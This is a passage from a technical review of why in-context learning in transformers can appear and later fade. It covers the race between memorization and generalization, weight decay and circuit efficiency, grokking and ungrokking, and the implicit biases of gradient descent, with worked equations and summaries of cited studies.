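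If the two parts are independent, as assumed, the IWL loss can be predicted from the ICL loss. Once ICL is strong, its loss on new items is about $e^{-w}$. On the IWL test, the query has no copy in the context, so the head retrieves the label of an unrelated item. That label is wrong half the time, which gives a loss of about $w$, so the average loss is about $w/2$. The IWL loss should therefore be about $-\tfrac12\log$ of the ICL loss. An ICL loss of 0.01 implies an IWL loss of 2.3, far worse than the 0.69 from guessing. In runs where ICL later faded, the transformer's losses followed this relation closely.

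These results support the minimal model as a description of one small transformer on one task with two labels. Nguyen and Reddy did not derive the model from the transformer, and they assumed that memorization and ICL run in separate parts. They caution that larger networks may contain many interacting circuits, and that natural tasks may not separate memorization from generalization as clearly.

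### Changing the speeds directly

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, directly changed the learning speeds. Their sequences come from Markov chains, in which a fixed table gives the probability of each next state based only on the current one. They drew $K$ such tables for 10 states, then trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state. The transformer can generalize with an induction circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages over what followed. It can also memorize, by identifying which training chain produced the sequence and using a stored version of that chain's table.

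Every run began by predicting from the overall frequency of each state. Runs with fewer than about 94 chains then memorized, while runs with more chains developed the induction circuit. At 94 chains, across 64 seeds, some runs developed the circuit early and the others never did, much as in the 2024 experiment.

Gibson and colleagues then slowed the formation of the induction circuit by shrinking the gradient on its first-layer attention, and the threshold roughly doubled. The architecture was the same, so a difference in capacity cannot explain the change. In another set of runs, they sped up memorization by giving the second MLP layer the identity of the chain that had produced the sequence, and the threshold rose tenfold. This also fits a race between memorization and induction, but it is weaker evidence against a capacity limit because the network no longer has to identify the chain.

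They explain the competition by adding a gate between the two parts, like the one in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*. Here the gate also scales the gradient that each part receives, so a part with little influence on the output learns slowly. If the gate adjusts faster than the parts learn, a small early lead can decide which solution develops, even if the other would have been more accurate after full training.

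Gibson and colleagues derived a different law for the waiting time in this task. When the network predicts only the state after the full sequence, the induction circuit forms in a time proportional to $N/\log N$, because weak correlations across the whole context add up. Going from 100 to 1,000 states then multiplies the wait by 6.7, compared with 10 under the 2024 formula. Simplified transformers trained with plain gradient methods matched the prediction, but the theory does not cover more sophisticated optimizers or position encodings.

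Other work supports the general finding that longer contexts delay ICL, although the exact law seems to depend on the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces an induction circuit to three growing parameters and proves bounds on its formation time in terms of context length. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that context length had the most influence on how long the loss plateaued in networks trained on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by fixed rules. However, lengthening the sequences shortened the plateau at first, because the extra context contained useful information.

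### When memorization comes first

Explaining away can also delay ICL without preventing it. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, analyzed a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. In their data, each common word has a usual partner, which the network can memorize, while rare words never recur and so require ICL. Sometimes a common word also appears with an unusual partner. The network memorized the usual partners first. Musat and colleagues proved that, once it has done so, the gradient for ICL shrinks to a fraction

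$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

of its former size, where $f_r$ is the share of queries that are rare words and $f_v$ is the share of common-word queries with an unusual partner.

If 10% of queries are rare and 5% of the others have an unusual partner, these make up 14.5% of all queries, so ICL learns at about a seventh of its former speed. If both shares are zero, memory is enough to answer every query and the gradient for ICL disappears, as it does in Nguyen and Reddy's model when $c_1$ reaches zero. Musat and colleagues also proved that, in long contexts, repeating the relevant pair $b$ times multiplies the gradient for ICL by $b$. This gives a mechanism for the 2022 finding that bursty data favor ICL. The proofs assume, among other idealizations, that word vectors are at right angles to each other and that output maps do not change during training.

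### Networks that learn to memorize faster

In the 2024 theory, the speed of memorization depends on the MLP and the dataset but not on attention. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found that this speed can also increase with training. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, some much more frequent than others, and after 40,000 steps replaced them all with new random sequences. Accuracy fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start of training. The sequences shared no structure that could have helped, so the networks had become better at memorizing. The largest one-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation.

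The race condition allows for a changing speed, because $I_K(\infty)$ is a total over the whole of training. The assumption that the strategies are independent is harder to defend. In the one-layer networks, the MLP stored the sequences, but the attention heads supplied information about which sequence it was processing, and networks with their attention weights fixed at zero failed to learn. The 2024 task avoids this dependence because the MLP needs only the query to recall a label. When a network has to recall something from a longer passage, attention may speed up both ICL and memorization. Later experiments on image classification show more directly that strategies can share parts.

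Nguyen and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer presentations to memorize a sequence. The race condition implies that a larger model should need more diverse data before ICL appears, unless its size speeds up learning ICL by as much. This experiment could not test that prediction because it used random sequences, which have no pattern to generalize.

A similar race occurs in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025) found that a model starts to produce good new images before it starts to reproduce its training images, and that the gap grows with the size of the training set. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero and Sclocchi (2025) found that memorization time is proportional to dataset size, a steeper law than $K^{0.7}$. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*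 (2026) reports that larger models start to memorize sooner. Favero and Sclocchi relate their law to a bound for kernel regression, which Turnbull and Simon used to reproduce the fading curve. The difference in timing therefore need not come from competing circuits either.

### Slow memorization and the later loss of ICL

If networks with diverse data are merely slow to memorize, they should still be moving toward memorization long after they have generalized. Raventós and colleagues had concluded that, above their threshold, further training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues disputed this. Over 100,000 training steps, their networks got closer to both ridge regression and the memorizing predictor, but their relative position between the two shifted toward memorizing. Extrapolating from this trend, they think it likely that networks would eventually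 memorize at every level of task diversity they examined.

Gibson and colleagues think that capacity does matter at higher diversity. They estimate that above about 7,000 chains their network would never switch to memorizing. They base this estimate partly on how steeply the time to memorize rises as diversity approaches that number. The likely bottleneck is the second MLP layer, which has to turn a chain's identity into its table of probabilities. On this view, learning speed sets the lower threshold of 94 chains, and capacity sets the upper one. Between the two thresholds, the network generalizes first because that is quicker to learn, and memorizes later because that gives a lower loss.

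Speed explains only the order of arrival in this account, and the 2024 minimal model shows what happens without a difference in final loss. After the network has acquired ICL, $w$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \left\langle e^{-\phi^{+}}\right\rangle e^{-w},$$

which is always positive. Memorization makes the growth of $w$ slower but never reverses it, because the context always contains the right answer and the attention term therefore never causes an error that training would correct. Nguyen and Reddy could make ICL fade in this model only by adding a penalty on the size of $w$.

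## Weight decay and pressure on the size of weights

A solution can fade without ever causing an error if something other than the loss, such as weight decay, shrinks its weights. The weight-decay explanation assumes that two solutions may need weights of different total size to produce the same output. A penalty on weight size then favors the solution with the smaller total. Once that solution produces enough of the output, the loss no longer keeps the other solution's weights large, and they shrink.

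The idea comes from research on grokking. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argued that a network groks when the general solution is slower to learn than the memorized one but needs smaller weights. In that case, the memorized solution is the transient one. By the same reasoning, a general solution can fade if the memorized one needs smaller weights.

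### Circuit efficiency

A classifier gives each possible label a score, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its logits, which makes its answers more confident. Reducing the loss therefore continues to increase the size of the weights while weight decay shrinks them, and training settles where the two effects balance.

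Varma and colleagues use "circuit" for any mechanism in the network that turns inputs into logits. One circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm (the square root of the sum of its squared weights).

Whether the less efficient circuit disappears or only shrinks depends on how quickly the cost rises with the output. Suppose a circuit consists of $k$ layers whose weights multiply together. Doubling every weight then multiplies the output by $2^k$, so an output of $z$ needs weights proportional to $z^{1/k}$. If two circuits agree on the training data and together must supply an output of $z_1 + z_2 = z$, their combined squared norm is

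$$P_1^2\, z_1^{2/k} + P_2^2\, z_2^{2/k},$$

where $P_1^2$ and $P_2^2$ are their squared norms at an output of 1. The loss depends only on the total, so the penalty alone determines the cheapest split. Suppose $P_1^2 = 1$ and $P_2^2 = 2$.

- At $k = 1$, each extra unit of output costs more than the one before. The cheapest split has $P_1^2 z_1 = P_2^2 z_2$, so the first circuit supplies two thirds of the output and the second supplies one third.
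- At $k = 2$, each unit costs 1 from the first circuit and 2 from the second, however much each already supplies. The first circuit therefore supplies everything, and would do so even if its advantage were tiny.
- At $k = 3$, each extra unit costs less than the one before, which favors concentration even more. For a total output of 8, the first circuit alone costs 4, the second alone costs 8, and an even split costs about 7.6.

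Varma and colleagues proved the general result, which also covers fractional $k$. Every circuit keeps some of the output when $k$ is below 2, but only the most efficient one survives once $k$ reaches 2. Their simulation of grokking used $k = 1.2$ and a memorizing circuit with twice the norm of the generalizing circuit. At those values, the split with the smallest weight decay penalty leaves the memorizing circuit with one ninth of the output.

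Gradient descent does not always find the split with the lowest weight penalty. In the three-layer example, moving one unit of output from the second circuit to the first raises the penalty from 8 to about 8.3 before further moves lower it. A network that uses only the higher-penalty circuit could therefore keep using it, unless the other circuit has already grown for another reason. The calculation also assumes that the circuits use separate weights. If they share some, the shared weights count only once toward the penalty.

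### Ungrokking

Varma and colleagues used efficiency to predict when a network would lose a general solution. Memorizing another example requires larger weights, but a rule that already covers the example needs no change. Memorizing should therefore require smaller weights than the rule when the dataset is below some critical size, and larger weights when it is above that size.

They tested this with a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible input pairs. To measure the weight norm needed for pure memorization, they trained networks on random labels, which follow no rule. To measure the norm needed for the general solution, they trained networks on large datasets and checked that more than 95% of the output came from the known trigonometric method for this task. At a fixed logit, the norm of the memorizing networks rose with the size of the dataset,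 while that of the general networks stayed flat. In both cases, the norm varied a lot between networks with different random starting weights.

They then trained networks on all the sums until they generalized, and continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494 sums. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the missing sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining sums stayed perfect. Varma and colleagues call this *ungrokking*. Networks often lose old skills when they train on new examples, but these networks were training only on sums they already answered correctly.

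The theory also predicts that the critical dataset size does not depend on the strength of weight decay. If two solutions fit the data equally well, doubling the decay strength doubles the penalty on both, so the one with smaller weights still has the lower penalty. In the experiments, the curves of final accuracy against dataset size almost coincided for different decay strengths, in modular addition and in most of nine other tasks. This is good evidence for an effect of weight norm, because if the later solution replaced the earlier one because it had a lower loss, despite having larger weights, changing the decay strength would change how much those weights offset that advantage.

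The critical size depends on where training starts. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, while networks that had first generalized on the full dataset needed only 800 to 1,000 to keep that accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call a single critical size an oversimplification. In ungrokking, unlike in the fading of in-context learning (ICL), the experimenters changed the training data partway through. On unchanged data, weight norm can make a solution fade only if the competing solution has a smaller norm and develops more slowly.

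### How a penalty can make ICL fade

Nguyen and Reddy added a penalty on $w$, the strength of the attention term in their minimal model. Let $c_3$ stand for $\langle e^{-\phi^+}\rangle$, which starts near 1 and falls toward 0 as the MLP memorizes. Once the network has acquired ICL, the penalized loss is

$$L \approx c_3\, e^{-w} + \frac{\lambda w^2}{2}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w e^{w} = c_3/\lambda$, so the preferred strength is

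$$w = W(c_3/\lambda).$$

Here $W$ is the Lambert function, defined by the property that $W(x)$ multiplied by its own exponential equals $x$. The MLP memorizes slowly after ICL appears, so $w$ has time to follow this value down. With $\lambda = 0.001$, it falls as follows:

| $c_3$ | Preferred $w$ | MLP logit for a training item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 4.6 |
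| 0.001 | 0.57 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 9.2 |

The last column is $-\ln c_3$, the MLP's output in favor of the correct label if it is equally confident about every training item. The MLP can only guess on a new item, and Nguyen and Reddy assume that it is about as confident in these guesses as it is on training items. If so, a wrong guess overrides the context once the MLP's logit exceeds $w$, which happens between the second and third rows. ICL accuracy would then be near chance while the attention term was still fairly strong. Nguyen and Reddy's own rule of thumb is that ICL fades when $w$ is about 1, which requires $c_3$ to be close to $\lambda$.

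The attention term fades even though it always points to the right label. As the MLP memorizes, keeping $w$ large lowers the loss by less and less, while the penalty for it stays the same. The penalty also speeds up the MLP's learning. At the value of $w$ that minimizes the loss plus the penalty, the remaining loss $c_3 e^{-w}$ equals $\lambda w$, so the MLP still has some error to learn from. Without the penalty, $w$ would keep growing and leave the MLP less error.

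In this model, any penalty on $w$, however small, eventually makes ICL fade, as long as the MLP can memorize well enough. In separate tests, $c_3$ fell below 0.00001. Nguyen and Reddy also reproduced fading in their one-layer transformer, but only when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the MLP weights. They then varied the weight decay on attention and recorded when ICL accuracy dropped from at least 99% to 90%. Stronger decay made the drop happen earlier. With very weak decay, the runs ended before the drop occurred, and with very strong decay, the network never acquired ICL.

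The model also predicts how the losses on the ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) tests should be related after ICL has faded. If the MLP's logits have size $\xi$, the IWL loss is about $e^{-\xi}$. On new items, the MLP is wrong half the time at a cost of about $\xi$, so the ICL loss is about $\xi/2$. This gives

$$L_{\text{ICL}} \approx -\tfrac12 \log L_{\text{IWL}},$$

the mirror image of the relation that holds while ICL is strong. An IWL loss of 0.01 implies an ICL loss of 2.3. The transformer's close match to these relations doesn't show that the penalty caused the fading. Neither relation contains $\lambda$, and anything else that weakened the attention term while the MLP memorized would produce the same curve.

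### How a penalty can preserve ICL

An L2 penalty had the opposite effect in the 2023 experiments on handwritten characters. Singh and colleagues added the penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss of their 12-layer transformer. As they increased $\lambda$ from zero, ICL declined more gently, and at higher values it did not decline during the period they tested. IWL became transient instead, as its score rose slightly and then fell.

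Singh and colleagues concluded that in-context learning needs smaller weights than in-weights learning. Varma and colleagues proposed that circuit efficiency explains this result. In-context learning is a general solution, so the size of the weights it needs should not increase with the number of characters, while the size needed to memorize the characters should.

When $\lambda$ exceeded 0.0001, ICL faded again and the IWL score never rose above zero. Singh and colleagues describe these networks as over-regularized, meaning the penalty was too strong for them to learn well. Another strategy may still have replaced ICL, because a network can fail the IWL test while relying on context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), as the two-layer network of 2025 did.

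Singh and colleagues also applied weight decay to one part of the network at a time. ICL lasted longer when they applied it only to the MLP layers or only to the image encoder, but still faded when they applied it only to the attention layers. Earlier research had located stored facts in MLP layers, so they took these results as evidence that ICL fades through competition with memorization, and that penalizing the weights used for memorization helps preserve ICL.

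These results are limited by having only two random seeds per setting, and a stable score on the ordinary ICL test is weaker evidence than a stable score on the flipped test. CIWL was also discovered later, and if it is what replaces ICL, we should compare ICL's weight norm with that of CIWL rather than pure IWL. In 2025, Singh and colleagues observed the switch to CIWL in a network with no MLP layers, so decay on MLP layers cannot be a general remedy.

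### Where the penalty falls

The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible if ICL depends mostly on attention weights and memorization depends mostly on weights elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that ICL needs squared weights totaling 60 in the attention layers and 20 elsewhere, while memorization needs 20 in the attention layers and 120 elsewhere.

| Where decay applies | Penalized weights for ICL | Penalized weights for memorization | Cheaper solution |
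|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 80 | 140 | ICL |
| Attention only | 60 | 20 | Memorization |
| Everything except attention | 20 | 120 | ICL |

Whether training favors ICL or memorization can therefore depend on which weights are decayed, even when the data and architecture stay the same. Decay on the whole network or on everything except attention protects ICL, as in the 2023 runs. Decay on attention alone favors memorization, as in Nguyen and Reddy's transformer. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that a single penalty on a complex network affects its parts in ways that are hard to separate, and that this might explain the 2023 findings.

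The strength of the penalty also matters if the losses differ. Suppose the memorizing solution's training loss is lower by 0.0006. With decay on the whole network, the ICL solution has 60 fewer units of squared weight, so its total of loss and penalty is lower only if $\lambda$ is greater than 0.00001. Below that value, ICL should still fade in the long run. This agrees with the gradual effect of L2 regularization reported in 2023, although a weak penalty could also just slow the decline.

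The runs with no penalty show that fading does not require weight decay. Nguyen and Reddy's statement that regularization is necessary applies only to their minimal model, where ICL never becomes the worse solution. In other settings, a lower loss can favor the later solution without any penalty. For regression, Turnbull and Simon derive the rise and fall of generalization from minimizing the training loss alone.

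The 2023 result for decay on attention alone is also ambiguous, because ICL would have faded in that network without any decay. If norm pressure contributed, ICL should have faded sooner with decay on attention than with no decay. Nguyen and Reddy's sweep shows that kind of acceleration in their smaller network.

### Weight decay in recent grokking experiments

Varma and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their explanation was incomplete, because networks sometimes grok without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent itself might also favor efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker but can still happen without it.

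Later experiments confirmed that grokking does not require decay. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that grokked modular arithmetic without decay while their weight norm rose throughout training, so a fall in total norm can't be the trigger for generalization in every case. A difference in efficiency between circuits could still matter, since a network can grow its most efficient circuit fastest while all its weights are growing. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) likewise finds, in a simplified model, that generalization can come late without decay, although regularization determines whether the network can reach a given test accuracy.

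Weight decay may also help for reasons unrelated to the size of the weights each solution needs. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) argues that, after a network has fitted its training data, most of the gradient can go into scaling up the logits without changing any answer. If the logits become large enough, rounding errors can stop learning. Weight decay counteracts the scaling and so lets the network keep learning. If so, generalization brought on by weight decay is not evidence that the general solution needs smaller weights. This explanation fits ungrokking less well, because there the general solution disappeared when the dataset shrank, even though weight decay was present throughout.

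The best amount of decay tends to be moderate. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks of about 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10, with only about ten runs per setting. The share of runs that grokked was 20% with no decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0. In the 2023 ICL runs, more regularization similarly helped the general solution up to a point and then destroyed it. Timing also matters. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) shows in one simplified model that decay applied only very early has almost no lasting effect.

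The same weight decay strength can have different effects under different optimizers. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too, so the penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less. AdamW avoids this by shrinking all weights directly, in proportion to their size. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that stronger decay clearly sped up grokking with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimizer, but found no evident trend with Adam. Singh and colleagues used Adam with an L2 penalty, while Varma and colleagues used AdamW, so their decay strengths are not comparable.

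A general solution can also fade without weight decay, even when the data doesn't change. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) continued training for about 10 million steps with weight decay set to zero, and networks that had grokked lost their test accuracy. The paper calls this "anti-grokking" and says that Varma and colleagues' theory does not predict it, because the theory assumes weight decay is present. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) found the same collapse in a GPT-2 model trained to grok. In a smaller network, adding weight decay made the collapse less severe but did not eliminate it. A weight penalty also protected the general solution in the 2023 ICL runs, where it faded without one.

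Weight decay also seems to reduce memorization in language models. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied the decay in a model with about one billion parameters and found that the gap between its loss on training text and on new text shrank steadily as decay increased. That gap does not measure ICL, but developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which might be another reason, besides the diversity of ordinary text, why ICL has not visibly faded in them. Singh and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023. They noted an earlier finding that weight decay improves language models only late in training, which may be when ICL would otherwise decline.

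## Early and late biases of gradient descent

Varma and colleagues explained grokking by assuming that the solution with smaller weights is also slower to learn. Researchers who study implicit bias try to derive this order of learning from gradient descent. A network with more weights than training examples usually has many weight settings that fit the data perfectly, and the *implicit bias* of a training algorithm is its tendency to reach some of these settings rather than others. This tendency can change during training. At first the loss moves the weights quickly, and the network settles on a solution close to its initial weights. Once the loss is nearly zero, much weaker forces, such as weight decay, can slowly move the network to another solution that fits just as well.

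### Large initial weights and fixed features

Consider a model with two weights whose output is $u^2 - v^2$. Both weights start at 100, so the output is 0, and the target is 1. Gradient descent can reach the target by raising $u$ and lowering $v$ by 0.0025 each. The sensitivity of the output to $u$, which is $2u$, then rises only from 200 to 200.005. If both weights start at 1 instead, each has to move by about 0.25, and the sensitivity rises from 2 to about 2.5.

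A network with large initial weights can fit its data while the derivatives of its output with respect to each weight stay almost constant. It then behaves like a *kernel* model, which has a fixed set of features and learns only how much each one contributes to the output. The features here are the derivatives at the start of training. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy regime. In the *rich* regime, the weights change enough relative to their size that the features change too.

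### The switching time

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, proved that weight decay can move a network from the kernel regime to the rich regime, and calculated when. They made these assumptions:

- Multiplying all the weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$, and the output varies smoothly with the weights.
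- The initial weights are $\alpha\bar\theta$, where $\bar\theta$ is a fixed vector and the scale $\alpha$ is very large. The initial output is zero for every input.
- The weight decay $\lambda$ is positive but small, and shrinks as a power of $\alpha$.
- Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.
- The initial features are enough to fit the training data.

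For a long time, weight decay shrinks the weights without much changing their direction, so that

$$\theta(t) \approx \alpha e^{-\lambda t}\,\bar\theta.$$

The kernel regime lasts as long as $\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$ is large, because tiny relative changes are then enough to fit the data. It ends when this factor gets down to about 1, at time

$$t^* = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}.$$

The classification theorem concerns the *margin*, which measures how far an example's score is on the correct side of the decision boundary. At time $(1-c)\,t^*$, for any $c$ between 0 and 1, the network matches the kernel classifier with the largest possible margin on the initial features. At some time between $t^*$ and $(1+c)\,t^*$, the direction of its weights satisfies the first-order conditions, which are necessary but not sufficient, for giving every training example a margin of at least 1 with the smallest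 possible weights. Lyu and colleagues proved a similar result for regression. Both results hold in the limit of infinite $\alpha$, so the switch in a real network will be less sharp.

To convert $t^*$ into training steps, we divide it by the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.01, each step shrinks the weights by one part in 100,000. Shrinking them a hundredfold takes $\ln(100)/0.00001$, or about 460,000 steps. With $c = 0.1$, the switch would occur between about 414,000 and 507,000 steps. Halving the decay would double the number of steps, but doubling the initial scale from 100 to 200 would add only about 69,000.

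Lyu and colleagues compared this with a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97. The network fitted its training data within a million steps, but its test accuracy stayed near chance until about 10 million. At the learning rate and weight decay they used, weights take 5 million steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7, so decay would produce a delay of about this length. The jump in accuracy came later with larger initial weights and earlier with stronger decay, until the decay became so strong that the network could no longer fit its training data. The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because its ReLU units are not smooth.

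In another test, a model saw 5% of a 97-by-97 multiplication table and had to fill in the rest. It fitted the known entries in about 10 steps, but its test loss fell sharply only after about a million steps. The formula puts this drop at about 230,000 steps, so it is a rough guide at a scale of only $\alpha = 10$.

### Misgrokking

The theorem specifies which solution comes first, but not which one generalizes. Lyu and colleagues used this to construct a case in which a network generalizes at first and then stops generalizing. They call this *misgrokking*.

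Their model extends the two-weight example to many inputs. Each input $x_k$ has a pair of weights $u_k$ and $v_k$, and the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_k w_k x_k, \qquad w_k = u_k^2 - v_k^2.$$

The output is always a weighted sum of the inputs, but the penalty on each weight $w_k$ changes during training. When $u_k$ and $v_k$ are large and nearly equal, the penalty for moving them far enough to produce $w_k$ is proportional to $w_k^2$. After they have shrunk, the penalty for producing $w_k$ is smallest when one of the pair is zero, and it then equals $|w_k|$. The model is therefore biased first toward a small sum of squared weights and later toward a small sum of their absolute values.

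Suppose a model has to output 1 on a single training example with inputs 1 and 0.9. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are 0.55 and 0.50, which use both inputs. The weights with the smallest sum of absolute values are 1 and 0, which ignore the second input. Both pairs of weights fit the example perfectly but give different outputs on new ones.

Whether the switch helps depends on the data. Lyu and colleagues first trained the model on 256 examples with 100,000 inputs each, where only three inputs determined the label. The early solution spread its weight over too many inputs and failed on new examples, while the late solution classified them all correctly. They then used 32 examples from two groups separated by a wide gap along a direction that generally involves many inputs. The early solution classified new examples perfectly, but after further training, test accuracy suddenly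 dropped to nearly 50%, which is chance level.

Gradient flow can only lower the training objective, which is the sum of the loss and the penalty, so the objective kept falling while the model lost a working solution. The model also has no separate circuits for the two solutions. The experiment shows that the order of the biases is enough to make a good solution transient, although Lyu and colleagues chose the data to produce this result.

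Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, extended the two-phase picture to a much broader class of losses without requiring large initial weights. They proved that, as $\lambda$ gets smaller, the weights first follow the path they would take without decay until they reach a connected set of solutions. Then, at times of order $1/\lambda$, they move slowly along this set in the direction that most reduces their norm. The theorem does not establish whether test error improves during this second phase. It assumes that the set of solutions is smooth and that the weights would stay bounded without decay. The second assumption excludes classification tasks that the network can solve perfectly, because the weights would grow forever on those tasks.

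### Growing margins without weight decay

This endless growth can change the solution. Minimizing cross-entropy keeps increasing the logits, so the margins grow too, and an example with a large margin $m$ contributes about $e^{-m}$ to the loss. If two examples have margins of 10 and 20, the first contributes about 22,000 times as much as the second, so nearly all of the gradient comes from it. Training therefore keeps turning the weights toward a solution where the smallest margin is larger.

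*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that the weights of a linear classifier converge to the direction with the largest margin, but extremely slowly. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the analysis to deeper networks whose output scales as a power of their weights. In these networks, a smoothed version of the smallest margin, relative to the weight norm, keeps increasing once the loss is low enough.

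This force can also produce grokking, but it may take a very long time. When Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their modular addition network, test accuracy rose from about zero to 100% as training time went from $10^{100}$ to $10^{10{,}000}$. Nobody could train the network for that long at a fixed learning rate, so they divided the learning rate by the loss, which made the steps larger as the loss shrank.

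### Drift along the zero-loss solutions

Noise can also move a network after it has fitted its data. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, so its steps vary around the true gradient. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied a version that also adds fresh noise to the labels at every step. This noise keeps the network moving even when it fits the true labels exactly.

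The two-weight model shows why this movement has a consistent direction. Let $r$ be its error on the noisy label and $\eta$ the learning rate. With a loss of $r^2/2$, a gradient step multiplies $u$ by $1 - 2\eta r$ and $v$ by $1 + 2\eta r$. Their product therefore changes to

$$u'v' = uv\,(1 - 4\eta^2 r^2).$$

The product of $u$ and $v$ shrinks whether the error is positive or negative. Many pairs of weights give the correct output of 1, including $u = 5.05$, $v = 4.95$ and $u = 1$, $v = 0$, and label noise slowly moves the model from the first pair toward the second. With a learning rate of 0.001 and label noise of ±1, the product takes roughly 1.15 million steps to shrink a hundredfold. A weight decay of 0.002 would shrink it at about the same rate. Halving the learning rate makes the drift take four times as long, and without noise the drift stops once the error reaches zero.

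Blanc and colleagues proved a more general result for networks trained on squared error. A setting of the weights with no training error attracts the noisy training process only if it is a local minimum, among such settings, of

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert \nabla_\theta h(x_i,\theta)\right\rVert^2,$$

where $h(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's output on training example $i$ and $n$ is the number of examples. $R$ measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. In the two-weight model it equals $4(u^2+v^2)$, so reducing it also reduces the weight norm. The two quantities need not agree in other networks.

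In one experiment, a model had to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error fell quickly to zero with or without label noise. The test error stayed high without noise, but with noise it also fell to zero, over a much longer period.

In *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, Li, Wang and Arora (2021) extended the analysis from about $\eta^{-1.6}$ steps to about $\eta^{-2}$, long enough for the drift to move the weights a substantial distance. They also proved that label noise can take a model out of the kernel regime, however large its initial weights. Their model has the same form as the one in the misgrokking experiment. If few of its $d$ inputs matter, the number of examples it needs with label noise grows only with the logarithm of $d$. Without noise, a model that stays in the kernel regime and is trained on $n$ examples has an expected test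 loss of at least $1 - n/d$ times the loss from always predicting zero. With 1,000 inputs and 100 examples, its expected test loss is at least 90% of the loss from always predicting zero.

Boursier and colleagues say they know of no grokking in regression without weight decay, but Lyu and colleagues had already pointed out that label noise produces it in this model.

### Jumps that cannot reverse

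In some networks, noise can cause a sudden change of solution that later training cannot undo. Wang and Jacot (2023) analyzed networks that multiply several weight matrices together and are trained with an L2 penalty, in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*. The task is to fill in the missing entries of a matrix, and solutions differ in *rank*, the number of independent patterns needed to build the matrix. With three or more layers, the penalized loss has separate local minima of different ranks.

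Wang and Jacot proved that, for a small enough penalty and learning rate, SGD can always jump from a higher-rank minimum to a lower-rank one but has zero probability of jumping back. The jump happens when, by chance, SGD draws its examples from only a few columns of the matrix for a long time. During that time, the penalty shrinks the weights for the other columns, and some patterns nearly disappear.

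In a three-layer network, the data gradient for a pattern in one layer is proportional to the product of its strengths in the other two. If the pattern has strength $a$ in each layer, this gradient is proportional to $a^2$, while the penalty shrinks the pattern in proportion to $a$. If the two forces are $a^2$ and $0.002a$, the penalty is stronger whenever $a$ is below 0.002. A pattern that gets this weak can never recover, even when its examples return.

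Wang and Jacot tested this on a two-by-two matrix in which the top right entry was missing:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & ? \\ 0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Filling in 4 gives a matrix of rank 1, and any other value gives rank 2. For a three-layer network, the smallest sum of squared weights that can represent a matrix is $3\sum_i s_i^{2/3}$, where the $s_i$ are its singular values (the strengths of its independent patterns). This sum is about 7.9 for the rank-1 matrix and about 5.9 for the best rank-2 matrix. With a small penalty, the one-way jump therefore takes the network to a solution with larger weights and a higher penalized loss. Comparing final losses or norms would predict a jump in the wrong direction.

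In the experiment, the network jumped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot made copies of it at various times and trained them with a weaker penalty and a lower learning rate. Copies made before the jump filled in the wrong value, and copies made afterwards found the right one. The original run needed a large penalty and learning rate because, as Wang and Jacot concede, the wait for the jump could otherwise be "absurdly large". Their proof also requires SGD to draw examples with replacement, whereas in practice each example usually appears once per pass through the data.

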